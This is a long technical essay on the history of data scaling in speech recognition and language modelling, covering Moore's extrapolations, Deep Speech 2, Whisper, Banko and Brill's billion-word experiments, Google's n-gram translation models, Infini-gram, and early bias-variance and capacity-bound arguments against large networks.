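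Moore extrapolated that a machine trained on 10,000 hours of speech, the amount a ten-year-old has heard, would still get 10 to 20 per cent of words wrong, although a ten-year-old understands speech well. He concluded that more data alone would not bring machines up to human level, and that the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope". He had been harsher in 2001, when he wrote that the research community "may be squandering its data resources".

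### Checking the calculation

Moore extended his lines to an error rate of zero, but people make errors too. If human listeners make a tenth as many errors as machines, the target for this system was about 2 per cent. The line that reaches zero at ten million hours reaches 2 per cent at about three million, so his choice of target made the requirement look about three times too large.

The choice of measurements matters far more. Here is what different pairs of points imply for the speech that people had transcribed by hand:

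| Points on the line | Fall per tenfold increase | Hours needed for zero errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours (53.1%) and 123 hours (18.0%) | 12.6 points | 3,300 |
| 1 hour (33.3%) and 123 hours (18.0%) | 7.3 points | 35,000 |
| 33 hours (20.7%) and 123 hours (18.0%) | 4.7 points | 790,000 |
| 67 hours (19.1%) and 123 hours (18.0%) | 4.2 points | 2.6 million |

One experiment thus supports estimates from a few thousand hours to a few million. Moore's upper figure of 800,000 matches a line through the points at 33 and 123 hours, so he probably fitted the flatter, right-hand part of the curve. That was sensible, since the slope at the end of the measured range is a better guide to what comes next than the slope at the start. But a small change in one error rate can change the estimate greatly. If the last error rate had been 18.2 per cent instead of 18.0, the line through the last two points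 would reach zero at 27 million hours instead of 2.6 million.

The table also shows that the curve flattens as data grows, even on a logarithmic scale. A straight line ignores this, so it was an optimistic choice. A power law makes the outlook much worse. Fitted to the unfiltered speech, it removes about 17 per cent of the errors with each tenfold increase. Both formulas pass through the measurements at 8 and 140 hours, but they soon part:

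| Hours of speech | Error rate by the straight line, % | Error rate by the power law, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (heard by age 10) | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| 150,000 (heard by age 80) | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| 1 million | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 million | about 0 | 8.6 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth would take about 450 trillion hours of speech, or three billion lifetimes, under the power law that later became the standard formula for learning curves. Anyone who had used that formula in 2003 would have been far more pessimistic than Moore was.

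His estimate also went wrong because the slope came from one type of acoustic model, at one laboratory, combined with a language model in one way. The data that Moore reprinted hint at this. Lamel's group repeated its training on untranscribed speech with a language model that had learned from only 1.8 million words of text instead of more than a billion. With the smaller text collection, the system got 37.4 per cent of words wrong after training on 135 hours of speech, while with the larger one it got 37.3 per cent wrong after only four hours. The extra text, which was cheap, made up for having less than a thirtieth of the audio, an effect that can't be seen on a chart that plots errors against hours of speech alone.

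### A different acoustic model

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), by Hinton, Deng and colleagues, described how most speech recognisers worked at the time. They cut the sound into very short frames and treated each speech sound as a sequence of states. A hidden Markov model represented how speech moved from one state to the next, and a sum of bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture, described what the frames in each state usually sounded like. Four research groups had replaced the mixtures with neural networks of many layers, which took in several frames at once and gave a probability for every state. The networks did better than the mixtures on a variety of tests, "sometimes by a large margin".

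Mixtures differ from neural networks much as n-gram models differ from the small neural language model from Montreal. Each state's mixture learns mostly from that state's own frames, so it describes a rare sound poorly. A network uses the same lower layers for all states, so what it learns from common sounds about background hiss or a speaker's pitch can help it with rare ones. The network can therefore make better use of additional recordings.

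*Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper from the Chinese internet company Baidu, measured how much speech recognition improved with more training data. Its first author was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Baidu's network turned sound directly into letters, without a pronunciation dictionary. The team trained it on random samples of its English recordings, from 1 per cent to the full collection, and tested it on ordinary and noisy speech.

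| Hours | Ordinary speech, % wrong | Noisy speech, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Baidu's researchers described this as a power law in which each tenfold increase in data removes about 40 per cent of the errors. Their description is a little too neat, since on ordinary speech the step from 120 to 1,200 hours removed 53 per cent and the step from 1,200 to 12,000 removed 39. Even so, the change from the older systems is enormous. When a tenfold increase removes 17 per cent of the errors, cutting them to a tenth takes about three trillion times as much data. When it removes 40 per cent, this takes about 30,000 times as much. (Baidu and the French group used different test recordings, so their absolute error rates are not comparable, and the slopes are comparable only roughly.)

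The network also had to be large enough to use the data. Trained on the full collection, a network with 18 million parameters got 10.59 per cent of words wrong on ordinary speech, while one of the same type with 100 million got 7.78 per cent wrong. Baidu still added an n-gram language model with Kneser-Ney smoothing, trained on 250 million lines of web text. This model cut a shallow network's errors by 48 per cent, but a deeper network's by only 36 per cent. The team suspected that the deeper network had learned more about English from the transcripts.

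Baidu's researchers concluded that recognisers would keep improving with more transcribed speech, and the company later looked for the same pattern in other tasks. The researchers also guessed that the variety of speakers, rooms, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the information to test this.

### Where the recordings came from

In 2003 Moore wrote that the field was moving from 50 to 500 to 5,000 hours of speech. He called millions of hours a "fantastic" amount and compared it with human lifetimes, which only makes sense as an argument if that much speech was out of reach. He did not claim that nobody could ever collect it.

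The method that Lamel's group was testing soon made recordings much easier to get. *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reported that BBN Technologies had cut its error rate by about 22 per cent in one round of improvements. The largest contribution came from thousands of hours of "found data", broadcasts that nobody had transcribed for research. At Cambridge, too, Gales, Kim and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Progress in the CU-HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* that large amounts of roughly transcribed speech had become available in the previous couple of years.

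The web then supplied far more speech. *Neural Speech Recognizer* (2016) notes that the captions people upload with their YouTube videos had "grown dramatically", enough to train a network that recognises whole words directly. *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (2019) describes models trained on a million hours of speech, of which people had transcribed only 7,000.

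Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. The team wrote filters to remove the worst transcripts rather than checking each one. These included transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, which are often all in capitals or have no commas. The team chose a standard model design so that any gain would come from the data.

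Carefully transcribed speech remained scarce. Radford and colleagues cite a project that combined seven collections of it, for a total of 5,140 hours. But researchers learned to work with worse transcripts, which were plentiful. Radford and colleagues wrote that the field had underappreciated simple scaling of this kind.

### Did the new slope last?

To test how much the amount of data mattered, Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on samples of the collection. Across 12 sets of English recordings, it got an average of 30.5 per cent of words wrong after training on 3,405 hours, 10.9 per cent after 54,486 and 9.9 per cent after the full 681,070. These hours include other languages and translation. The next table shows all these experiments on one scale.

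| Training data | Hours | Errors removed per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news, machine transcripts (2000) | 8 to 140 | 17% |
| Broadcast news, human transcripts (2002) | 1 to 123 | 25% |
| Deep Speech 2, ordinary speech | 120 to 1,200 | 53% |
| Deep Speech 2, ordinary speech | 1,200 to 12,000 | 39% |
| Whisper, tested on English | 3,405 to 54,486 | 57% |
| Whisper, tested on English | 54,486 to 681,070 | 8% |
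| Whisper, tested on many languages | 3,405 to 54,486 | 54% |
| Whisper, tested on many languages | 54,486 to 681,070 | 18% |

Beyond 54,000 hours, the returns in English fell well below those of the systems from 2000. Across many languages, they fell to about the same level as those systems. Radford and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Either the model may have been too small, or not trained for long enough, to benefit from so much speech, or speech recognition may have been approaching the point where more data stops helping. They said they could not tell from their experiments which explanation was right.

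OpenAI trained the large-v3 version of *Whisper* on one million hours of web audio with existing transcripts and another four million hours that the previous version had transcribed, according to its model card. Large-v3 made 10 to 20 per cent fewer errors than the previous version in a wide variety of languages, with about seven times as much data. At that rate, a tenfold increase would have removed perhaps 11 to 23 per cent of the errors. More data still helped, but about as slowly as in the results that had discouraged Moore.

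Whisper's collection added variety as well as hours. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 that had learned transcription from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. On new recordings from that collection, both got 2.7 per cent of words wrong. On the 13 other test sets, which included meetings, telephone calls and regional accents, wav2vec 2.0 got an average of 29.3 per cent wrong and Whisper 12.8. This fits Baidu's guess about variety and resembles Rosenfeld's experience with Switchboard, where newspaper text did little to help a machine transcribe telephone conversations.

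### Human performance as a ceiling

*Deep Speech 2* reported that Baidu's system beat paid transcribers on three of four test sets of read speech recorded in quiet conditions. The team therefore suspected that a general system had "little room" to improve on such speech without being adapted to the material. Seven years later, Radford and colleagues noted that the best error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test had since fallen from 5.3 to 1.4 per cent, a 73 per cent drop that they called unanticipated.

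The comparison is slightly unfair, because the team that reached 1.4 per cent had adapted its system to LibriSpeech, and Baidu had allowed for such adaptation. But Whisper's 2.7 per cent is half of Baidu's figure, and OpenAI used none of LibriSpeech's training recordings, while Baidu used 960 hours of them. So the forecast was wrong even about general systems. Baidu's researchers had just measured a power law with no sign of an end, but they still expected progress to stop near the human error rate.

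That error rate was a poor guide to the lowest rate achievable. Baidu hired workers online, had two of them transcribe each clip and kept the better attempt. Those transcripts had 5.0 and 8.1 per cent of words wrong on two sets of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the studies that Lippmann collected, native speakers who listened to sentences from the same newspaper got between about 1 and 2.6 per cent wrong. The sentences and recording conditions differed, and the listeners' motivation probably did too. A machine could make fewer errors than Baidu's workers and still make more than Lippmann's listeners, and nothing prevents a machine from making fewer errors than people do.

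Human performance is still a useful yardstick if people and machines transcribe the same recordings. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to professional transcription services. The services that used only people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and one whose transcribers had computer assistance beat it by 1.15 points.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native speakers of British English and several recognisers on sentences mixed with static or pub noise. Some of the speakers wore a cotton face mask. The listeners still did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the standard Whisper. But according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where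 it matched them. Chodroff found this impressive because the sentences came without context and their words were hard to guess, so the machine had to rely on sound, the skill in which Lippmann had found machines weakest.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the machines. Researchers at Stanford found that systems trained on millions of hours of speech recognise speech in noise as well as a person with normal hearing or, at worst, a mild hearing impairment, according to Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*. But when people can't make out a sentence, they tend to write down a fragment of it, whereas Whisper tends to fill the gap with something fluent and wrong. Counting wrong words doesn't weight these errors by the harm they may do.

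### What Moore got right

Moore estimated that machines would need two to three orders of magnitude more speech than a person. Large-v3 learned from five million hours, 500 times as much as the ten-year-old in his estimate has heard, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more. The match is partly luck, since the five million hours cover about a hundred languages and a machine transcribed most of the audio. But his broad claim that machines need far more speech than people has held up. The University of Zurich puts large-v3's training at over 500 years of nonstop speech and quotes Chodroff as saying that people reach the same performance in "just a handful of years".

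Moore was also right that error rates had to start falling faster as data grew. On the old trend, even Whisper's 680,000 hours would have left an error rate on broadcast news of about 5 per cent by the straight line and nearly 11 per cent by the power law. He was less right about how to bring the change about. In 2001 he called for "more structured models", much as Rosenfeld had wanted to add linguistic knowledge to language models, and in the 2003 paper he asked more generally for methods that make better use of existing data. The systems that made error rates fall faster had less built-in structure than those of his day. Baidu dropped the pronunciation dictionary, and OpenAI used a general-purpose network rather than one designed for speech.

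### Results from 2026

Recognisers still make many errors on noisy recordings and non-standard speech. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) covers recordings from real situations in a range of subjects, with at least ten hours of English in each. Google's Chirp 3 got 6.25 per cent of words wrong in its best subject and 27.63 per cent in its worst. Microsoft's Azure service had slightly higher error rates in both its best and worst subjects. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, still call reliability in difficult acoustic conditions an open concern, especially across several languages. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports lasting gaps between standard and minority varieties of English.

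The gaps are widest where recordings are scarce. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) tested models on three Ghanaian languages, Dagbani, Ewe and Twi, using 50 recordings from each data set. The models built for these languages got between 54 and 75 per cent of words wrong. Google's general-purpose model, Gemma 3n, made more errors in Ewe and Twi than there were words to transcribe.

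Radford and colleagues found that the amount of transcribed speech in a language predicted Whisper's error rate in that language quite well, and that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in speech. If the same rule applied to the Ghanaian models, cutting the error rate from 60 per cent to 15 would take 256 times as much transcribed speech.

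## 2001 to 2012: experiments with web-scale text that found no plateau

Unlike transcribed speech, written text was plentiful around 2000. The web already held hundreds of billions of words, but NLP researchers mostly developed and compared their methods on collections of a million words or fewer. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) experimented with a thousand times as much text.

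The two researchers worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. They considered refining the learning algorithms or designing more sophisticated features, but either would have taken a lot of work, so they first tried giving an existing method much more text.

### Choosing between "then" and "than"

The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than", "weather" and "whether", or "to", "two" and "too". A program replaces each of these words in a text with a marker, and the learning algorithm must use the surrounding words to choose the right one. Anyone can make training examples at no cost, because a well-edited text contains the right answers.

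Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four algorithms on growing samples of this text and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* excluded from the training text. Three of the algorithms (winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes) combined many clues, including nearby words and their parts of speech. The fourth, a "memory-based" learner, used only the words immediately before and after. It picked the candidate that had appeared most often between those two words, or used one neighbour alone if the pair was not in the training text.

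Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, all the way to a billion words. The memory-based learner was among the best algorithms at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the algorithm that had done worst at a million improved greatly. Banko and Brill concluded that comparing methods on a million words does little to show which is better with more text. Combining three of the algorithms by vote, a popular way to improve accuracy, helped when there was very little text but did slightly worse than the best single algorithm on the largest collections.

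They published exact accuracies for two of the word pairs. For the middle rows of the table, they gave the computer the right answers for only a million words. They trained ten classifiers on those words, used them to label more text, and expanded the training data with the examples on which all ten agreed.

| Training text | then/than, % right | among/between, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with right answers | 96.24 | 81.83 |
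| plus 10 million labeled by machine | 96.20 | 83.35 |
| plus 100 million labeled by machine | 97.15 | 82.70 |
| plus 500 million labeled by machine | 95.88 | 82.48 |
| 1 billion words with right answers | 98.78 | 90.21 |

When all the training examples were correctly labelled, the thousandfold increase in data removed 68 per cent of the errors on "then" and "than" and 46 per cent of those on "among" and "between". Each tenfold increase therefore removed about 31 and 19 per cent of the errors, respectively. These reductions were larger than those for the French radio recordings that discouraged Moore, but smaller than those for Baidu's neural network. With machine-generated labels, accuracy rose a little and then fell, probably because the examples on which all ten classifiers agreed were not typical.

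The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. A line drawn through the two end points would reach that limit at about 28 billion words for "then" and "than" and at about three trillion for "among" and "between". The experiment found no plateau up to a billion words, a range in which many researchers had expected one, but it doesn't show how the curve bends beyond that.

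### The errors that remained

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill asked when learning algorithms would stop benefiting from more data. They trained winnow, then the best published method for the task, on up to a million words and plotted its accuracy on an ordinary scale. The curve, they wrote, "might lead one to believe that only minor gains are to be had" from more text. Published curves for parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, also seemed to level off near a million words. None of these studies had used enough data to tell whether the plateau was real or produced by the choice of axis.

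The pair then examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words:

- In 57 per cent of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in the training text. One example was "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site."
- In 42 per cent, the nearby words fitted more than one candidate, as in "It's like you're king of the hill."
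- The remaining 1 per cent were mistakes in the newspaper.

More text could in principle correct the errors in the first group but not those in the second, because the algorithm had no access to the information it needed. Even after a billion words of training text, more text could therefore still have removed over half of winnow's errors. The rest would have remained as long as the algorithm used the same clues, just as a trigram model makes some errors however much text it is trained on. The sample came from one algorithm and one task, but few studies in this period separated errors caused by too little data from errors caused by the model's limits.

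### Google's translation models

In 2005 Franz Och, who had helped invent the leading methods of statistical translation before he joined Google, gave a talk to translation researchers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes it from the memory of a co-author who was there. Och showed a bar chart of translation quality against the number of training words, revealing one bar at a time. Quality kept rising, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. The audience was visibly shaken, and doctoral students wondered whether their unfinished dissertations still mattered.

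Translation was well suited to such an experiment. Human translations are in limited supply, but the language model in a statistical translation system can learn from any English text, so Google could train it on unlabeled text from the web.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, explained how the company trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens. Kneser-Ney smoothing was too cumbersome at that scale, since it requires extra statistics about every sequence and the counts were spread over many machines. The team replaced it with a rule so crude that they named it "stupid backoff". For a trigram model it is:

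S(w | u, v) = f(w | u, v) if the trigram occurred in the training text, and 0.4 × S(w | v) if it did not

Here f is again the relative frequency, and 0.4 is a fixed penalty for using a shorter context. In the earlier "party on" example, "Tuesday" gets a score of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, where 0.01 is its frequency after "on" alone, and "Stan" keeps its inflated 0.05. The frequencies of the words that did follow "party on" already add up to 1, so adding scores for unseen words brings the total above 1. The scores are therefore not probabilities and can't be used to calculate perplexity, but they only have to rank candidate translations.

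Stupid backoff did worse than Kneser-Ney smoothing when trained on little text, but the difference shrank as the amount of text grew. Goodman had found the same pattern for several of his techniques.

Brants and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of news text added roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, and each doubling of general web text about 0.15. *Distributed Language Models*, a later tutorial by Brants and Xu (2009), described the gains as nearly constant for each doubling, even at two trillion tokens.

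News probably helped more because it was closer to the documents the system had to translate. But the team added the web pages last, when the model had already learned from billions of words of news, so the smaller gain might also be an early sign of flattening. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It does show that, at least for the longer n-grams Google used, improvement didn't stop completely at the few billion words IBM had informally estimated for trigrams.

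A small experiment by an outsider was less encouraging. In *using google as language model* (2006), Deniz Yuret used Google's counts of how often phrases appeared on the web to predict a short text from a collection of British English. With sequences of up to six words, the loss was 8.53 bits per word, only 0.05 bits lower than with sequences of up to four. Yuret compared this with less than 7 bits for the best models that Chen and Goodman had trained on only ten million words. The comparison is rough because the test covered 1,557 words and used a different kind of text from the published results. Still, it shows how someone who tried web-scale counts in 2006 could have found them unimpressive.

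### Larger tables for voice search

Google also used n-gram models to recognise spoken search queries. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, presents results for three models that all learned from the same 230 billion words of typed queries:

| Model | Stored n-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram, heavily pruned | 15 million | 190 |
| Trigram, complete | 7.7 billion | 132 |
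| Five-gram | 12.7 billion | 108 |

Pruning removes the n-grams that matter least, so that a recogniser can search the model quickly. Keeping every n-gram reduced perplexity by 31 per cent, and extending the context from two words to four reduced it by another 18 per cent. Both reductions are noteworthy or better by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb. Word error rates fell along with perplexity as the models grew.

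The amount of text had largely solved the problem of missing trigrams. Only 3 per cent of the trigrams in new queries were absent from the training data, compared with a third in Rosenfeld's newspaper articles, though queries are probably also more repetitive than articles. But 23 per cent of five-grams were still missing, so more queries could still improve a five-gram model, even though they would add little to a trigram model.

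Chelba compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion words of queries. With more text, the perplexity of a six-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing fell from 114.5 to 87.9. The perplexity of a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary of it forward, fell only from 111.1 to 101.0. The network therefore did much worse than the six-gram model on the larger set, after doing slightly better on the smaller one.

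The table of n-grams grew from 4.1 billion entries to 24.5 billion, while the neural network had 4.1 billion parameters in both cases. An n-gram model grows automatically when its training text contains new sequences, but designers choose a network's size, and nobody had enlarged this one to go with the extra text. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that counting benefits more from data than neural networks do.

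Under the heading "Is Bigger Better?", Chelba answered "YES!", but he had reservations. A trigram model trained on both recent and older queries had a worse perplexity (132) than one trained only on recent queries (121), though the comparison is imperfect because their vocabularies differed. A model trained on American queries did about twice as badly on British ones as a model trained on British queries. Engineers could also usually prune a model to a tenth of its size with little loss in performance. Chelba wrote that adding data and parameters "becomes unproductive after a while". He was one of the people with the most data, but seventeen years after Rosenfeld reported IBM's estimate of the plateau, he still didn't know where it was. He listed as an open problem whether, for a given source of text and a given n, there is an amount of data beyond which the model stops improving.

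### What Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued

Three Google researchers made a general argument from this experience in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They took the title from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about how well mathematics describes nature. They noted that simple formulas explain much of physics, but an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They suggested that researchers might never find an elegant theory of language, and advised them to accept the complexity and learn it from data.

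In the article, the three also argued against the "semantic web", a plan to have people label web pages with machine-readable descriptions of their meaning. They considered this too expensive and wanted computers to learn meaning from the pages as they were.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" is best known for claiming that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. People often remember this as "more data beats better algorithms", which is a stronger claim, because the comparison leaves open which model would win if both had a lot of data. The paper is also optimistic only about tasks that people already do and that leave large amounts of data behind. Translation and speech recognition had done well because translators publish translations and broadcasters publish captions, whereas hardly anyone draws the grammatical structure of a sentence unless paid to. Nor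 does the paper treat data as enough by itself. It says that Google's trillion-word collection could serve as a complete model for certain tasks, if only one knew how to extract the model from it.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* ends with two recommendations. The first is to learn from unlabeled text, because there is so much more of it. Developers of today's language models do this in pretraining. The second is to represent the data with a "nonparametric" model, such as an n-gram table, which grows with the data and keeps its details instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. However, the systems that went furthest with unlabeled text were neural networks, which do summarise the data in a fixed set of parameters.

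### Why many researchers were not persuaded

Translation researchers could not ignore the results, but researchers elsewhere in NLP could more easily treat them as a special case. Banko and Brill had already given the main reason when they wrote that their finding might have "somewhat limited ramifications", since very few tasks come with free labels.

They estimated what it would cost to label a billion words with parts of speech. If a program got 95 per cent of the labels right and a person checked every one, at about 5.5 seconds each, the work would take 1.5 million hours and cost 15 million dollars at ten dollars an hour. They said this was clearly not feasible. Software that could point out exactly the wrong labels would cut the cost to two million dollars, or to 200,000 if each correction also fixed nine similar mistakes, but nobody had such software. The experiment with machine-made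 labels didn't suggest a cheap way around the problem either, because accuracy soon began to fall.

They still concluded that the field should put more effort into enlarging its labeled collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. They did not propose training one model on unlabeled text and then using it for many tasks, the approach that later made the shortage of labels much less of a problem.

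The small gain from each doubling of the text was another obstacle. At 0.15 BLEU points per doubling, gaining one point takes almost seven doublings, or about a hundred times as much text. Even at half a point per doubling, gaining five points takes about a thousand times as much. A research group that could find a method worth one point had little reason to wait for a hundredfold increase in text, particularly if it couldn't process that much.

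Two trillion tokens yielded about 400 billion n-grams. Even with the compression methods Brants and Xu describe, which store each n-gram in three bytes, the table takes up 1.2 terabytes. A translation program has to look up n-grams constantly, so Google spread the table over many machines and sent requests in batches. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006) announced that the company would share counts from a trillion words of web text, which gave outsiders some of the benefit. According to Saphra and colleagues, large commercial systems still led the rankings for translation into English until 2013, and such unequal access to computers is one reason for disbelief that recurs with later models.

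An academic group with modest hardware ended this lead. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues wrote software that sorted the counts on disk instead of holding them all in memory. On one machine, they built a complete Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days, and it improved translations in three language pairs by 0.8 BLEU points. Collections of that scale have since become ordinary. In 2026 Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues publicly released 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages.

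Finally, better counts did not look like progress towards understanding language. Rosenfeld's complaint that n-gram models could just as well be modelling arbitrary symbols applied equally to models trained on two million tokens and on two trillion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, collected reactions to the Google article, including a reply titled "Strings are not Meanings" and another, "Unreasonable Hypocrisy", that the blogger found vitriolic.

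Many translation researchers therefore kept adding grammar and meaning to their systems. These additions often helped when there was little text to learn from, and Google tested the promising ones at full scale. But Saphra and colleagues report that Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired, and that the work on syntax and semantics produced no lasting inventions. The researchers who doubted that counting could go much further were closer to the truth. In 2016 Google replaced the phrase table with a neural network, and research on the older method quickly faded.

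### Counting with five trillion tokens

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied counting to today's text by building an n-gram model on five trillion tokens with no limit on n. To predict the next token, the program finds the longest stretch of text just before it that also occurs somewhere in the collection, and counts what came next in those places. A table of all such sequences would be impossibly large, with at least two quadrillion entries, so the program instead keeps a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and the program can find and count them in milliseconds.

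For their main analysis, the team used 360 billion tokens and removed documents that overlapped with the test texts, so the model could not copy the answer. They counted a prediction as right if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The unlimited model was right for 47 per cent of tokens in human writing, compared with 29 per cent for a five-gram model. When the unlimited model found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than three quarters of the time.

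Such long matches are uncommon, and the median match was six tokens long even with thousands of times more text than Rosenfeld had. A counting model can use only the part of the context that appears word for word in its data, while a neural network can use a whole page it has never seen. Infini-gram was therefore good at completing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as producing the first token of a name when the clue lay further back.

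Liu and colleagues did not calculate a perplexity for the counts alone, because a single token with a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. For more than half of all tokens, the matching passages had only one continuation, so the model gave it a probability of 1 and everything else 0. That continuation was wrong a quarter of the time, so over 12 per cent of the tokens in the test texts got a probability of zero.

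The exact gap to modern neural models is therefore unknown. A billion-word benchmark in Chelba's slides gives an idea of the gap for smoothed n-gram models, which avoid zero probabilities. A Kneser-Ney five-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6 on it, and a recurrent network trained on the same text had 51.3, which is 24 per cent lower. Neural models have improved a great deal since.

The counts still contain information that neural networks do not capture. Liu and colleagues averaged predictions from counts over 1.8 trillion tokens with those of neural models. This improved the perplexity of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 5.43 to 4.42, better than the 4.65 of the 70-billion-parameter version on its own. The larger version also improved, to 3.95. In preliminary experiments, however, the combination did not help with writing text and could make it worse. The counts sometimes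 predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic.

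## 1988 to 2019: why larger neural networks were expected to overfit

The Montreal team's small neural network had performed competitively with n-gram models in 2000, but the usual advice was against building much larger networks. At the start of *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard (1989) took it as common knowledge that a model with too many parameters for its data does not generalise well. Such a model overfits, meaning it fits accidents of its training data and does worse on new data.

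### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave the statistical argument. Suppose that a network has to predict the price y of a flat from its floor area x. Flats of the same size sell at different prices, so the best possible prediction is the average price for that size, written E[y|x]. A network trained on a data set D predicts f(x; D), and a different data set would have produced a different prediction. Averaged over all data sets of the same size, the squared distance from the best prediction is

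E_D[(f(x; D) − E[y|x])²] = (E_D[f(x; D)] − E[y|x])² + E_D[(f(x; D) − E_D[f(x; D)])²]

This follows from adding and subtracting the average prediction E_D[f(x; D)] inside the square on the left, then multiplying out. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the best one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the data set the engineer happened to collect.

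Suppose that the best prediction is 20, and that a small and a large network each train on three different data sets (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Predictions | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15, 16, 17 | 16 | 16 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Large | 12, 20, 28 | 20 | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The large network is right on average, but an engineer has only one data set and could easily get a prediction of 12 or 28. More data would reduce the variance, but Geman and colleagues thought that hard problems in vision and speech would take a prohibitive amount, and that faster computers would not help. They called the networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception". They argued that learning such tasks was essentially impossible unless designers first built the right assumptions into the machine. Rosenfeld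 and Moore later asked for much the same kind of built-in assumptions in language and speech.

Geman and colleagues also trained networks on 200 images of handwritten digits, flipping a fifth of the pixels to make the task harder, and varied the number of hidden units (the units between input and output). As the networks grew, bias fell and variance mostly rose, but variance dipped in the largest ones. A network with 24 hidden units had about 6,400 parameters, or 32 for every training image. The researchers attributed the dip to complications in training, including their decision to stop it early.

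The formula holds for any method of prediction and doesn't include the size of the model. The claim that variance must keep rising with size was separate and rested on experience with small networks and other statistical methods.

### The capacity bound

Another line of theory guaranteed a limit on the gap between a network's error rates on its training examples and on new ones. If someone picks a network before looking at the data, its error rate on m examples varies like the share of heads in m coin tosses, and differs from the true rate by roughly 1/√m. Training, however, picks a network because it does well on those examples, so its low error rate on them may be partly luck. If thousands of people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, someone will probably get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss correctly.

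If there are K possible networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32W) different networks with W parameters. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22W, so the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between training and test error is about √(11W/m), where m is the number of training examples.

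The standard version replaces ln K with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the network can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The gap then grows with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that a network's VC dimension is closely related to its number of weights, which are nearly all of its parameters. In both versions, the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of examples.

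For a network with 100,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples, the ratio W/m is 100 and the formula gives a gap of √1,100, or about 33. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this result doesn't rule out any error rate. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 1,100 examples per parameter, or 110 million in all.

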